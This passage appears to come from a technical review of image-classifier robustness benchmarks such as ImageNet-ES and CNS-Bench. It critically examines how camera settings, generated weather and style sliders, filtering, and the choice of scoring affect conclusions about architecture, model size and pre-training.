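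A screen gives off its own light, so room lighting has a limited effect on it. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore photographed printed pictures under six lighting arrangements. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 images, taken with the same 27 combinations of camera settings and five automatic shots. The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the networks that both studies tested. "Average" is the mean accuracy over all 27 combinations, and "best" is the highest accuracy for any single combination.

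| Network | Originals | Screen, automatic | Screen, average | Screen, best | Prints, automatic | Prints, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 | 17.6 | 12.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 | 21.8 | 14.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 60.1 | 65.6 | 89.0 | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 | 45.5 | 29.3 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 | 62.8 | 35.3 |

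At the best camera settings, accuracy on photos of a screen is close to accuracy on the original images, so photographing a screen does little harm in itself. The choice of settings matters far more. With the room lights on, ResNet-50 labelled 79.0% of images correctly at its five best settings and 4.5% at its five worst. The gap between networks can also widen, as with DINOv2-g, which leads ResNet-50 by 8 percentage points on the originals and by 52 on photos of the screen taken with automatic settings.

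Most networks did worse with automatic exposure than with the average manual setting when photographing a screen, but all of them did better with it on prints. This may be because a camera facing a bright screen in a dark room raises the exposure to suit the dark surroundings, which overexposes the screen. If so, the poor screen results are weak evidence of how automatic exposure performs in ordinary scenes.

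No single setting suits both datasets. On the screen, ResNet-50 reached an accuracy of 80.1% with a setting chosen for the screen, but only 49.5% with the setting chosen for both datasets and all twelve networks in the 2025 study. Fast exposures that had worked well on the bright screen often produced images of prints that the networks classified with low confidence.

The 2025 study also reports that always picking the best of the 27 shots for each picture and network would give an average accuracy of 95.4% on the screen, above the 90.7% on the originals. But this calculation counts a picture as correct if the network classifies any of its 27 shots correctly, so one lucky guess is enough. A method that Baek and colleagues call Lens chooses the shot on which the network is most confident, without using the label. It reached 85.6% on the screen and 59.8% on prints.

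Altering the finished image worked less well than changing the exposure. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each new image. Adding digital changes in brightness, hue and saturation to the altered copies that these methods use lowered the accuracy of all seven on the automatic shots of the screen. The best of the seven reached 58.2% without the added changes, while the paper's own method, which combines several shots with different camera settings, reached 87.9%. Taking all 27 shots requires 2.41 seconds, so the full version suits only scenes that stay still.

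Training on digital corruptions didn't reliably help either. In the 2024 study, training a ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Replacing half of the training images with rephotographed ones raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% and also raised it slightly on ImageNet-C.

Baek and colleagues observed that some of the images that networks classified best looked too light for people to make out easily, while people could make out some of the images that networks classified worst. They judged this by looking at examples, so it isn't clear how often it happens.

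Both datasets use flat, still pictures, so a long exposure or a wide aperture adds light without causing motion blur or blurring the background. New lamps can brighten the paper but don't move the shadows in the printed scene. The datasets therefore mainly test exposure and sensor noise, and testing motion blur, background blur and shadows would need real objects.

### What physical units make comparable

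Camera settings are measured in standard units, unlike the severity levels of ImageNet-C. But one setting alone is rarely enough to predict how an image will look.

| Quantity | Unit | What else determines the effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Light falling on the scene | Lux | How much the objects reflect, and the camera settings |
| Exposure time | Seconds | Scene brightness, aperture, ISO and any movement |
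| Aperture | f-number | Focal length, sensor size and the distances in the scene |
| Amplification | ISO | The light collected and the noise of the sensor |
| Lens error | Wavelengths | The type of aberration and the size of the sensor's pixels |
| Blur radius | Pixels | The size of the image |

The main tables for ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES Diverse list exposure time, aperture and ISO, but for lighting they list lamp settings rather than lux. Another laboratory could copy the camera settings and still get darker pictures if its lamps were weaker.

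For a fixed scene, brightness before clipping is proportional to exposure time × ISO / N², where N is the f-number. By this formula, the brightest of the 27 combinations is about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, a range of about 17 stops. Very different settings can give similar brightness. A quarter of a second at f/9 and ISO 250 produces a picture about 20% brighter than a thousandth of a second at f/5 and ISO 16000. But the first setting collects 77 times as much light, so the random variation in its photon count is about nine times smaller relative to the signal. If a classifier succeeds on the first picture and fails on the second, noise is a more likely cause than brightness.

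The effect of a blur radius measured in pixels depends on the image's resolution. A radius of three pixels is 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 0.13% of a 2,240-pixel one. If a tester blurs the large image and then shrinks it for the classifier, most of the blur disappears. Müller and colleagues avoid this by resizing and cropping every image to 224 pixels before blurring it.

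## How can an image generator produce a shift in small steps?

A text-to-image generator can add snow to a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Early tests switched a condition such as snow on or off by changing the prompt. A gradual test has to increase the snow in small steps while keeping the same subject, such as a husky, in the picture.

### Switching a condition on with words

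In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images of ImageNet classes under 23 conditions, such as "in the snow", "at night" and "oil painting". The prompt can be misleading. A ResNet-50 correctly classified only 2% of the images from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass", but grass was not the main cause. Plates in ImageNet photographs usually have food on them, whereas Stable Diffusion drew almost all of its plates empty.

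To remove this difference, Vendrow and colleagues used textual inversion, which gives the generator a new word for each ImageNet class. The generator represents each word as a list of numbers. Textual inversion adjusts only the new word's list, until the word produces images like the ImageNet photographs of that class. With the new word for "plate", putting the plate in the grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%, while making it empty lowered accuracy to 6%.

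Textual inversion makes the plates look like ImageNet's plates, but it doesn't keep a plate the same from one image to the next. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. Even with the same seed, a different prompt changes the process from the first step, and the early steps largely determine the layout. Adding "in heavy snow" may therefore also change the husky's shape, size or pose, and the classifier may fail because of that change instead of the snow.

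*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by editing real photographs. One program writes a caption, a language model changes one element of it, and a diffusion model edits the photograph to match. For some of its steps, the diffusion model reuses internal maps from the original picture, which helps preserve the layout. Large changes, such as new weather, allow fewer of these steps.

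Prabhu and colleagues also ran the photographs through the generator without any edit. ResNet-50 scored 79.9% on both the originals and these reconstructions, so the processing did not measurably lower accuracy. It scored 74.0% on the edited images. However, 15 volunteers judged the original label plausible for only 95% of a sample of 50 edited images. If the same is true of the whole set, false labels could explain up to about four of the 5.9 points lost.

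*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) generated images combining 113 classes with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials, such as "a backpack in the wheat field". A CLIP model labelled about 94% to 96% of these images correctly, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that four models, three of them versions of CLIP, all mislabelled. After human checks, 4,835 images remained. ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on them, against 67.7% on ImageNet. Like ImageNet-V, the set of harmful viewpoints, ImageNet-D is a collection of hard cases, so its scores don't estimate how often a classifier fails when the background is unusual.

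### From a switch to a slider

CNS-Bench gradually changes the generator itself instead of changing the prompt. Dünkel and colleagues start from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and use textual inversion, which learns new words for the prompts. In a test on 100 randomly chosen classes, the new words raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted images from 68% to 74%. They also lowered the FID between the generated images and ImageNet, a measure of the distance between two collections of images, from 33.8 to 27.1. The generated images were closer to ImageNet but still distinguishable from it.

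The gradual control comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an inexpensive way to modify a trained network. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, A and B. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, A might have four columns and B four rows, so that training sets 8,000 numbers instead of a million. *Concept Sliders* (2023) proposed using such an adapter as an adjustable control. If θ stands for all the generator's original weights and θ_LoRA for the adapter's additions, the weights at scale s are

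θ(s) = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

To train the adapter for huskies and snow, Dünkel and colleagues use two descriptions: c, "husky", and c₊, "husky in heavy snow", with the learned word in place of "husky". Given only c, the adapted generator should produce an image X with a probability proportional to

p(X | c) · p(X | c₊)^η,

where p is the original generator's distribution and η is a fixed weight. An image has a high probability under this product only if it suits both descriptions. In practice, training brings the adapted generator's prediction of the noise close to a combination of the original generator's predictions for the two descriptions.

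After training, the tester keeps the prompt and seed fixed and changes only s. At s = 0 the adapter has no effect. The value of s is only a nominal severity because it multiplies weights inside a network. An image at s = 2 may not show twice as much snow as one at s = 1.

The adapter is also inactive for the first 25 of the 100 steps used to generate an image, so those steps are identical at every scale. The broad layout of the picture is already in place when the adapter starts to act. Starting it earlier would allow a stronger effect but would also change the husky more.

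Each combination of class and shift has its own adapter, 1,400 in all. Dünkel and colleagues want each adapter to capture how a shift looks for that class, including things that tend to accompany it in real life. This may make the images more natural, but it also mixes other changes in with the shift. If pictures of huskies in snow often contain sleds, for example, the adapter may add a sled along with the snow.

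A simpler method, tried first, gradually moved the numerical form of the prompt toward the shifted description. It worked for some classes, but for others it produced unrealistic images, changed the layout or failed to increase the shift steadily.

### Which shifts the benchmark contains

Six of the 14 shifts are weather or airborne dirt: heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The other eight are styles: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. Some of these styles are nuisances only in a loose sense. For example, a plush toy in the shape of a husky counts as a husky here, although a person might reasonably call it a toy.

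CNS-Bench does not include shifts in viewpoint, lighting or blur, so it provides no direct evidence about them. A similar method might work for lighting. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes an adapter for another generator that turns the lights in a scene on or off, depending on the sign of the adapter's weight. To use it for a gradual test, a tester would have to check what the images look like at the weights in between.

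For each of 14 shifts and 100 classes, Dünkel and colleagues generated images from 50 seeds at six scales, from 0 to 2.5. This produced 420,000 images in 70,000 sequences of six. They kept a sequence only if all six images were valid, which left 192,168 images, or about 46%.

At scale 0 the adapter is off, so the same class and seed should produce the same image for all 14 shifts. The benchmark's 32,028 unshifted images should therefore include at most 5,000 different ones.

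### Removing images that no longer show the object

A strong adapter can distort a husky until it is no longer recognisable as a husky. To build a filter for such out-of-class images, Dünkel and colleagues first collected about 18,000 images with snow and cartoon effects. They accepted the easy images automatically, mainly because several classifiers had labelled them correctly. Graduate students judged the remaining 2,700, with two students per image.

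The filter consists of four similarity tests. For a husky in snow, they compare:

- the image with the text "a picture of a husky", using CLIP
- the image with the text "a picture of a husky in heavy snow", using CLIP
- the image with its unshifted version, using CLIP's image features
- the image with its unshifted version, using DINOv2's features

The team set each threshold so that the test would catch more than 90% of out-of-class images. The filter removes an image if two of the four tests reject it.

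| Filter | Out-of-class images removed (%) | Valid images removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP text similarity alone | 90 | 36 |
| Four tests combined | 88 | 12 |

The second column of numbers is the false-positive rate, which matters because valid images that are unusual by CLIP's measure are often hard for other classifiers too. Suppose that 90 of 100 generated images still show a husky, and that a classifier labels 60 of those 90 correctly. Its accuracy on valid images is 67%. Without a filter, its measured accuracy would be 60%, because the ten images that no longer show a husky would count as errors. If a filter removed those ten images and also 20 of the 30 valid images that the classifier got wrong, the test would lose most of the classifier's real failures, and measured accuracy would rise to 60 out of 70, or 86%.

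Dünkel and colleagues found the same effect, to a lesser degree, when they measured ResNet-50's accuracy drop on the labelled images. The drop was smaller on images filtered with CLIP alone than on images that people had accepted as valid. With the combined filter, it was close to the drop on the images people had accepted.

These error rates come from snow and cartoon images only, so the filter may work less well on the other 12 shifts. Dünkel and colleagues also appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same labelled images they used to evaluate the filter, which would make its performance look somewhat better than it is. Some of the classifiers they tested are versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and these may have an advantage because the filter removes images that CLIP and DINOv2 match poorly with the class or the original.

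To check the finished benchmark, people looked at 300 randomly chosen images and judged three to be out of class, a rate of 1% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2% to 2.9%). The errors may be more common at high scales. Only about 50 of the 300 images would be at scale 2.5, so if all three errors were among them, the rate at that scale would be about 6%.

### Does a higher scale mean more snow?

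A failure point is meaningful only if the shift becomes stronger as s increases. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to measure whether each increase of 0.5 made the image match the description of the shift more closely, and it did in 73% of cases. If the steps were independent, the measured shift would rise at all five steps in only about one sequence in five. Some of the apparent reversals may be errors in CLIP's measurement, but a classifier that fails at 1.5 and recovers at 2.0 may simply have received an easier image.

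The CLIP score also does not measure how much the rest of the picture changes. *FreeSliders* (2025), which presents another way to make such controls, proposes separate measures for range, smoothness and preservation. Its preservation score is the average perceptual distance between the original image and the images at other scales. A control that did nothing would have a perfect preservation score, so the three measures are useful only together.

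Human judgments show more directly what the scale means. The middle column of the table shows how often people found the shift clearly visible. The last column, measured before out-of-class images were filtered out, shows the share of labelled snow and cartoon images that still counted as showing their class.

| Scale | Shift clearly visible (%) | Object still in its class, before filtering (%) |
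|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 24 | 98 |
| 1.5 | 49 | 92 |
| 2.0 | 76 | 84 |
| 2.5 | 84 | 71 |

At scale 1.0, three quarters of the images had no clearly visible shift, so high accuracy there is weak evidence of robustness to snow or fog. At 2.5, the shift was usually visible, but nearly three in ten of the unfiltered images no longer clearly showed their class. So the generator produces an obvious shift and reliably keeps the object only within quite a narrow range of scales. The two columns come from different samples, so they show this trade-off only approximately.

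The filter may also favor sequences in which the adapter had little effect. Two of its four tests compare the shifted image with the original, and an image that has hardly changed passes both. For example, if the adapter is meant to add heavy snow to an image of a husky, the filter is more likely to keep a result with only a few flakes than one with a blizzard.

### Comparison with real photographs

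To check how realistic the generated weather is, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs and tested it on images of real and generated weather. They generated new images of OOD-CV's ten kinds of object, with scales up to 3.0 and the adapter active for 85% of the steps. Accuracy on these images stayed at about 95% up to scale 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog.

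Accuracy on the real photographs was much lower. OOD-CV labels them only as "weather", so the team used CLIP to sort them:

| Weather | Photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7 |

Fog was the hardest condition in both tests, but the result for real fog depends on only 24 photographs, of which ResNet-50 labelled 15 correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 43% to 79%, which is too wide to show that fog is harder than snow. The photographs also can't show which generated scale corresponds to real fog, because they aren't graded by severity. Differences other than the milder weather in the generated images may also explain the large gap in accuracy, such as the object being partly hidden in some of the photographs.

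A training experiment provides evidence for the eight styles in CNS-Bench, which were inspired by ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of CNS-Bench images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R but fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

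The generated styles evidently share something with real artworks, since training on them helped. The experiment didn't include a comparison with a network trained on styles from ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show that the sliders were necessary for the improvement. It also provides little evidence about the weather images or the spacing of the scales.

### How filtering changes the sample

Before any shift is applied, the images that pass the filter are easier to classify than ImageNet photographs. Dünkel and colleagues report that ResNet-50 classifies about 91% of the unshifted benchmark images correctly, compared with 80.2% of ImageNet's validation photographs. ResNet-18 scores 90% on the benchmark images and 71.5% on the photographs. The unshifted images hardly distinguish between the two networks, whose accuracies differ by about one point on them and by almost nine points on the photographs.

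Part of the difference comes from the choice of classes. In a check with snow and cartoon images, ResNet-50 had a higher starting accuracy on the 100 selected classes than on all 1,000, but its average accuracy drops were similar. This suggests that the choice of classes affects the starting accuracy more than the measured drop.

Filtering probably explains much of the rest. Before filtering, ResNet-50 correctly classified 74% of unshifted images generated with the learned words, though that test may have used other classes and another version of the network. The filter removed a whole sequence if the object became unrecognisable at any scale. If a small or unusual husky became unrecognisable at 2.5, the filter therefore also removed its image at 0.5, even if that image was valid.

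Keeping only complete sequences means that every scale contains the same objects, so a fall in accuracy between scales 1.5 and 2.0 can't come from testing different huskies. But the results then apply only to objects that remain recognisable throughout the range, which are probably larger and more typical than average. The accuracy drops may therefore be smaller than they would be for all huskies in the same weather.

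Dünkel and colleagues caution that biases from the generator's training data and differences between real and generated images can distort the results. Outsiders can examine the filter only in part, because the team did not publish all the rejected images. But they can use the published sliders to generate new sequences and ask people to judge both the images the filter accepts and those it removes.

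## What did gradual weather and style shifts show about classifiers?

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on the filtered CNS-Bench images and compared them by architecture, size and pre-training. They compared architectures using five networks of similar size, all trained with labels on ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They compared sizes using smaller and larger versions of the same design. To compare pre-training, they kept one architecture and varied its training before the final stage. Every classifier chose among all 1,000 classes, although the images show only 100 of them.

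Mild shifts had little effect on accuracy. Averaged over the 14 shifts, no classifier lost more than two percentage points at scale 1.0, where people could clearly see the shift in only a quarter of the images. At scale 2.5, ResNet-18 lost 19 points and a large version of CLIP lost 5.

The summary scores are the corruption error (CE) and relative corruption error (rCE) from ImageNet-C, averaged over the 14 shifts. They are scaled so that AlexNet scores 1 instead of 100. Lower is better. The table gives accuracy in percent at five of the six scales.

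| Network | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | CE | rCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 73 | 0.498 | 0.790 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 | 0.569 | 0.926 |
| DeiT3-B | 91 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 79 | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 | 0.359 | 0.686 |
| VMamba | 91 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 0.371 | 0.574 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 83 | 0.419 | 0.274 |

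ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 and DeiT3-B are transformers with essentially the same architecture but different training. VMamba is a state-space model, which processes the patches of an image in sequence and updates a running summary. CLIP was not part of the architecture comparison. The CLIP version in the table takes images 336 pixels wide and had no further training on ImageNet.

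### Fewer errors or smaller losses

Dünkel and colleagues conclude from rCE that visual state-space models are more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. VMamba has an rCE of 0.574, compared with 0.686 for ConvNeXt-B. But ConvNeXt-B has the better CE, 0.359 compared with VMamba's 0.371. ConvNeXt-B starts two points ahead, the two models are level at scales 1.5 and 2.0, and VMamba is about one point ahead at 2.5.

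VMamba loses less accuracy as the shift grows, as measured by rCE, but ConvNeXt-B has a slightly lower CE, which means it makes slightly fewer mistakes over the tested range. Someone who expects only light snow would do better with ConvNeXt-B. The choice is less clear for heavy snow, because the accuracies in the table are averaged over all 14 shifts and rounded to whole points.

DeiT3-B has a better rCE than ConvNeXt-B, 0.610 against 0.686, but its rounded accuracy is not higher at any scale. It is two points behind at first, one point behind at 1.5 and 2.0, and level at 2.5. Dünkel and colleagues write that transformers with modern training outperform modern convolutional networks "across all shift severities". The two networks' average accuracy drops are equal to the nearest point at scales 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. At 2.5, DeiT3-B loses 12 points and ConvNeXt-B loses 13.

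Part of the gap in rCE may come from how the score averages over shifts. As in the mCE, AlexNet's results act as weights, so a point lost on a shift that hardly affects AlexNet counts heavily. A comparison of two CLIP versions suggests that this effect can be large. In Dünkel and colleagues' full results, the ViT-B/32 version loses no more accuracy on average than the ResNet-50 version at any scale, and at scale 2.5 it loses 10 points while the ResNet-50 version loses 14. But their rCEs are almost the same, at 0.591 for ViT-B/32 and 0.587 for ResNet-50.

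The comparison also mixes architecture with training. Besides ViT-B/16 and DeiT3-B, the study includes DeiT-B, an earlier transformer of the same size and basic design. All three were trained on the same labelled images, but their rCEs are 0.926 for ViT-B/16, 0.610 for DeiT3-B and 0.746 for DeiT-B. This range of 0.316 is nearly three times the gap between VMamba and ConvNeXt-B. Since VMamba is the only state-space model in the study, its result could reflect its training as much as its architecture.

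### Rankings that cross under the painting shift

The ranking of the five networks in the architecture comparison changed as the painting effect grew stronger. ViT-B/16 had a smaller accuracy drop than the others at a low scale and a larger one at high scales. A single average over all scales would hide this change. Under the cartoon effect, the ranking stayed the same at every scale.

These ranks compare drops in accuracy rather than accuracy itself. Although ViT-B/16 leads at low scales, ConvNeXt-B was probably still more accurate on images shifted only slightly towards the painting style. Averaged over all shifts, ViT-B/16's accuracy starts six points below ConvNeXt-B's, and neither network loses more than about a point at scale 1.0.

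CLIP and ConvNeXt-B are a clearer example of two models whose accuracy curves cross. The CLIP model in the table is five points behind ConvNeXt-B on unshifted images, one point ahead at scale 2.0 and four points ahead at 2.5. A test at a single scale would therefore favor ConvNeXt-B at 1.0 and CLIP at 2.5. However, the benchmark's CLIP-based filter may have contributed to CLIP's lead at the larger scales.

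To judge whether differences between networks were more than noise, Dünkel and colleagues put a one-sigma confidence interval around each accuracy. If the intervals of two networks overlapped, both received the same rank. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent images is

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and a one-sigma interval runs from p − σ to p + σ. CNS-Bench has an average of about 2,300 images per shift and scale. At 85% accuracy, σ is then about 0.75 percentage points, so two networks have to be about 1.5 points apart to receive different ranks.

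The painting shift is their example of rank changes that remain under this rule. They also plot intervals for painting, cartoon and snow, and report that "some ranking changes are statistically stable", but don't list the pairs of networks. Their claim that rankings also change under other shifts therefore has less support than the painting result.

Even for painting, non-overlapping one-sigma intervals are weak evidence that two networks differ in accuracy. If two networks were equally accurate and their errors were independent, their intervals would still fail to overlap about 16% of the time. Five networks form ten pairs, so chance alone would produce one or two false differences at each scale.

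A crossing is less likely to occur by chance, because it needs a difference in each direction. For one pair of networks and two given scales, the probability of a false crossing is about 1% if the results at the two scales are independent. But ten pairs and 14 shifts give 140 opportunities, so one or two false crossings would not be surprising.

These calculations treat the networks' errors as independent, although all the networks were tested on the same images. If two networks tend to fail on the same images, the difference between them is more certain than their separate intervals suggest. But many images show the same class, and a network that mislabels one generated husky is likely to mislabel others. The 2,300 images therefore contain less information than 2,300 unrelated ones would, so the true intervals are wider. A stronger test would compare two networks image by image and estimate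 the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole classes.

### Gradual failures in snow, sudden ones in cartoons

Dünkel and colleagues collected the failure points of individual images into a histogram for each network and shift. Write h(s) for the share of images that a network labels correctly at every scale below s and first mislabels at s. If no image recovers at a higher scale, then

A(s) = A(0) − [h(0.5) + h(1.0) + … + h(s)].

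Bars of equal height mean that accuracy falls at a constant rate, bars that grow with s mean that it falls at an increasing rate, and one tall bar means that it falls suddenly.

The number of failure points grew gradually with scale under snow, while most failure points under the cartoon effect were around scale 1.5. The cartoon effect also reduced accuracy much more overall, with published plots showing drops of up to about 40 points, compared with only about 10 for snow.

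Dünkel and colleagues explain that failures under snow are gradual because snow mostly adds a disturbance or covers part of the object. They suggest that the cartoon effect may occur because classifiers switch to the ImageNet class "comic book". A husky drawn in a few flat colors might keep its label until the drawing style becomes more prominent than the dog, and many images could reach that stage at similar scales. They don't report how often the classifiers predicted "comic book".

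A tester could easily check this explanation by counting the wrong answers at each scale to see whether "comic book" accounts for the increase at 1.5. They could also repeat the experiment with only the 100 benchmark classes as possible answers, which would exclude "comic book". If the tall bar disappeared, the list of labels would be part of the cause. Some of these errors might also be reasonable, since a person could describe a page with a drawn husky as a comic book.

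The image generator could also explain this pattern. The scale gives only a nominal severity, and the generator may turn a photograph into a cartoon quite suddenly between 1.0 and 1.5. Failures would then bunch at 1.5 even if the classifiers responded smoothly to the visible change. Plotting failures against a measured severity, such as how strongly people judge each image to look like a cartoon, could separate the two explanations.

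Comparing two classifiers on the same shift avoids much of this problem, because both see the same images. Under the painting effect, DeiT3-B's failures increased gradually, while ConvNeXt-B's rose sharply at 1.5. A sudden change in the images might explain why failures rise at 1.5, but not why they rise more sharply for ConvNeXt-B. This comparison is therefore better evidence about classifiers than the contrast between snow and cartoons.

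Each of these histograms has only five bars, spaced half a unit of scale apart. To find out how sudden the cartoon failures are, testers could use the published sliders to generate images at smaller steps, such as 1.1 and 1.2.

### Does size help by itself?

Larger DeiT3 networks mostly did better, though not at every step:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CE | rCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
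| DeiT3-S | 22 | 81.3 | 0.400 | 0.747 |
| DeiT3-M | 39 | 82.9 | 0.387 | 0.758 |
| DeiT3-B | 87 | 83.7 | 0.396 | 0.610 |
| DeiT3-L | 304 | 84.6 | 0.382 | 0.574 |
| DeiT3-H | 632 | 85.1 | 0.353 | 0.583 |

Whether deeper ResNets were more robust depends on the measure. The rCE fell from 0.954 for ResNet-18 to 0.790 for ResNet-152, but the CE was almost the same, at 0.493 and 0.498. ResNet-34 had the best CE of the family, 0.440. ResNet-152's accuracy is ten points higher than ResNet-18's on ImageNet photographs, but about one point lower on the benchmark's unshifted images. ResNet-152 lost less accuracy under the shifts, but only enough to offset this lower starting accuracy.

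In the DeiT3 family, ImageNet accuracy rises with every increase in size. Larger networks might therefore do better on shifted images simply because they are better classifiers. To separate the two effects, Dünkel and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. With x for size, y for accuracy on shifted images and z for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it is

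r(x, y given z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)],

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. The result for the DeiT3 family was −0.358. Taken at face value, this means that of two DeiT3 networks with the same ImageNet accuracy, the larger one would tend to do slightly worse on shifted images. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that better clean accuracy explains the improvement and that the number of parameters does not.

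They call the correlation significantly negative, but the family has only five members. If each network contributes one average value, a partial correlation of −0.358 has a p-value of about 0.64, which is no evidence of a negative relationship. Counting each shift and scale separately would give many more data points, but they would still come from the same five networks. The result is a good reason not to credit size itself with the improvement, but it is too weak to show that size does harm.

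In a related correction, Dünkel and colleagues fitted a straight line to results from 16 classifiers trained with labels on ImageNet, to predict accuracy on shifted images from ImageNet accuracy. They then measured how far each classifier lay above or below the line, a form of effective robustness. ConvNeXt-B did better than DeiT3-B by this measure, which reverses their uncorrected order.

But the correction itself can hardly have caused the reversal. ConvNeXt-B's ImageNet accuracy is 83.8% and DeiT3-B's is 83.7%, so the line predicts almost the same shifted accuracy for both. The scores differ because the rCE counts only the accuracy each network loses relative to the benchmark's own unshifted images. It therefore leaves out ConvNeXt-B's two-point lead on those images, which the corrected score includes.

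### What the pre-training comparison supports

For the third axis, Dünkel and colleagues compared five versions of ViT-B/16. Two learned from labels alone, one of which started on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes. The other three started with self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, on the standard ImageNet images. MAE learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, while DINOv1 and MoCo v3 learn to produce similar internal descriptions for altered versions of the same image. All three then trained further with labels. The last row of the table adds DeiT3-B for comparison.

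| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | CE | rCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, standard ImageNet | 76.8 | 0.569 | 0.926 |
| Labels, ImageNet-21k first | 77.7 | 0.460 | 0.722 |
| MAE | 83.7 | 0.386 | 0.732 |
| MoCo v3 | 83.2 | 0.379 | 0.669 |
| DINOv1 | 82.5 | 0.412 | 0.636 or 0.676 |
| DeiT3-B (labels, newer recipe) | 83.7 | 0.396 | 0.610 |

DINOv1 has two values because the main text and the supplement give different numbers. Dünkel and colleagues give 0.636 in the main comparison and name DINOv1 as the best of the five versions. The supplement lists 0.676, which would put it just behind MoCo v3. The two numbers differ by one digit, so one may be a typing error.

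The accuracies at each scale can't settle whether DINOv1 or MoCo v3 does better on rCE, because the DINOv1 entry is inconsistent. It gives an accuracy of 91% on unshifted images and 84% at scale 2.5, a difference of seven points, but lists the drop as four. The order remains open until someone recalculates the score. MoCo v3 does better on CE, with 0.379 against DINOv1's 0.412.

The broader claim is that self-supervised learning improves robustness more than additional labelled data does. MoCo v3 and DINOv1 (with either value) have a better rCE than the version trained on ImageNet-21k, while MAE's is slightly worse, at 0.732 against 0.722. All three self-supervised versions have a better CE, but their ImageNet accuracy is also about five to six points higher, so the CE comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage is specific to shifted images.

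DeiT3-B is another reason for caution, because it learned only from labeled images from standard ImageNet, yet its rCE of 0.610 is better than that of any self-supervised version. Labels alone can evidently work well with a suitable training recipe, and the older ViT-B/16 is a weak representative of supervised learning.

The final training also matters. Dünkel and colleagues tested a DINO network whose pre-trained weights were kept fixed, with only a simple classifier on top trained on labels. Its rCE was 0.851, far worse than either value for the version in which all the weights were trained further. The comparison is evidence that certain complete training procedures are useful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning without labels.

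### A classifier built from an image generator

Dünkel and colleagues also tested a diffusion classifier, which uses an image generator to label images. The method adds noise to an image and uses the generator to predict that noise once for each possible class. The class that gives the most accurate prediction becomes the label. This requires running a large network many times for each image. These experiments took about 4,000 GPU hours, compared with about 1,000 for the whole main benchmark.

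Because of this cost, the test covered only snow and cartoons at four scales, with at most 20 images for each combination of class, shift and scale. The total was about 12,000 images, roughly 6% of the full benchmark. On these same images, accuracy dropped by an average of 10.6 points for the diffusion classifier, 7 for a ViT trained with labels and 5 for MAE. The diffusion classifier fell further behind as the shifts grew stronger.

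A gap of several points on 12,000 images is unlikely to be sampling noise alone, even allowing for how similar images within a class are. But the test included only one diffusion classifier and two of the 14 shifts, one of which was the unusually damaging cartoon effect. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that diffusion classifiers in general are less robust than ordinary ones, but the experiment supports this only for the classifier tested, on snow and cartoons. Other diffusion classifiers or shifts could give a different result.

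## Does a good ImageNet-C score predict robustness to other shifts?

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C takes far less work than testing it on real snow or unusual camera angles. If a good ImageNet-C score reliably predicted robustness to other shifts, testers could often skip the harder tests. Whether it predicts robustness to a particular shift depends on what that shift has in common with ImageNet-C's corruptions and on the classifier's training data.

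### The case against transfer

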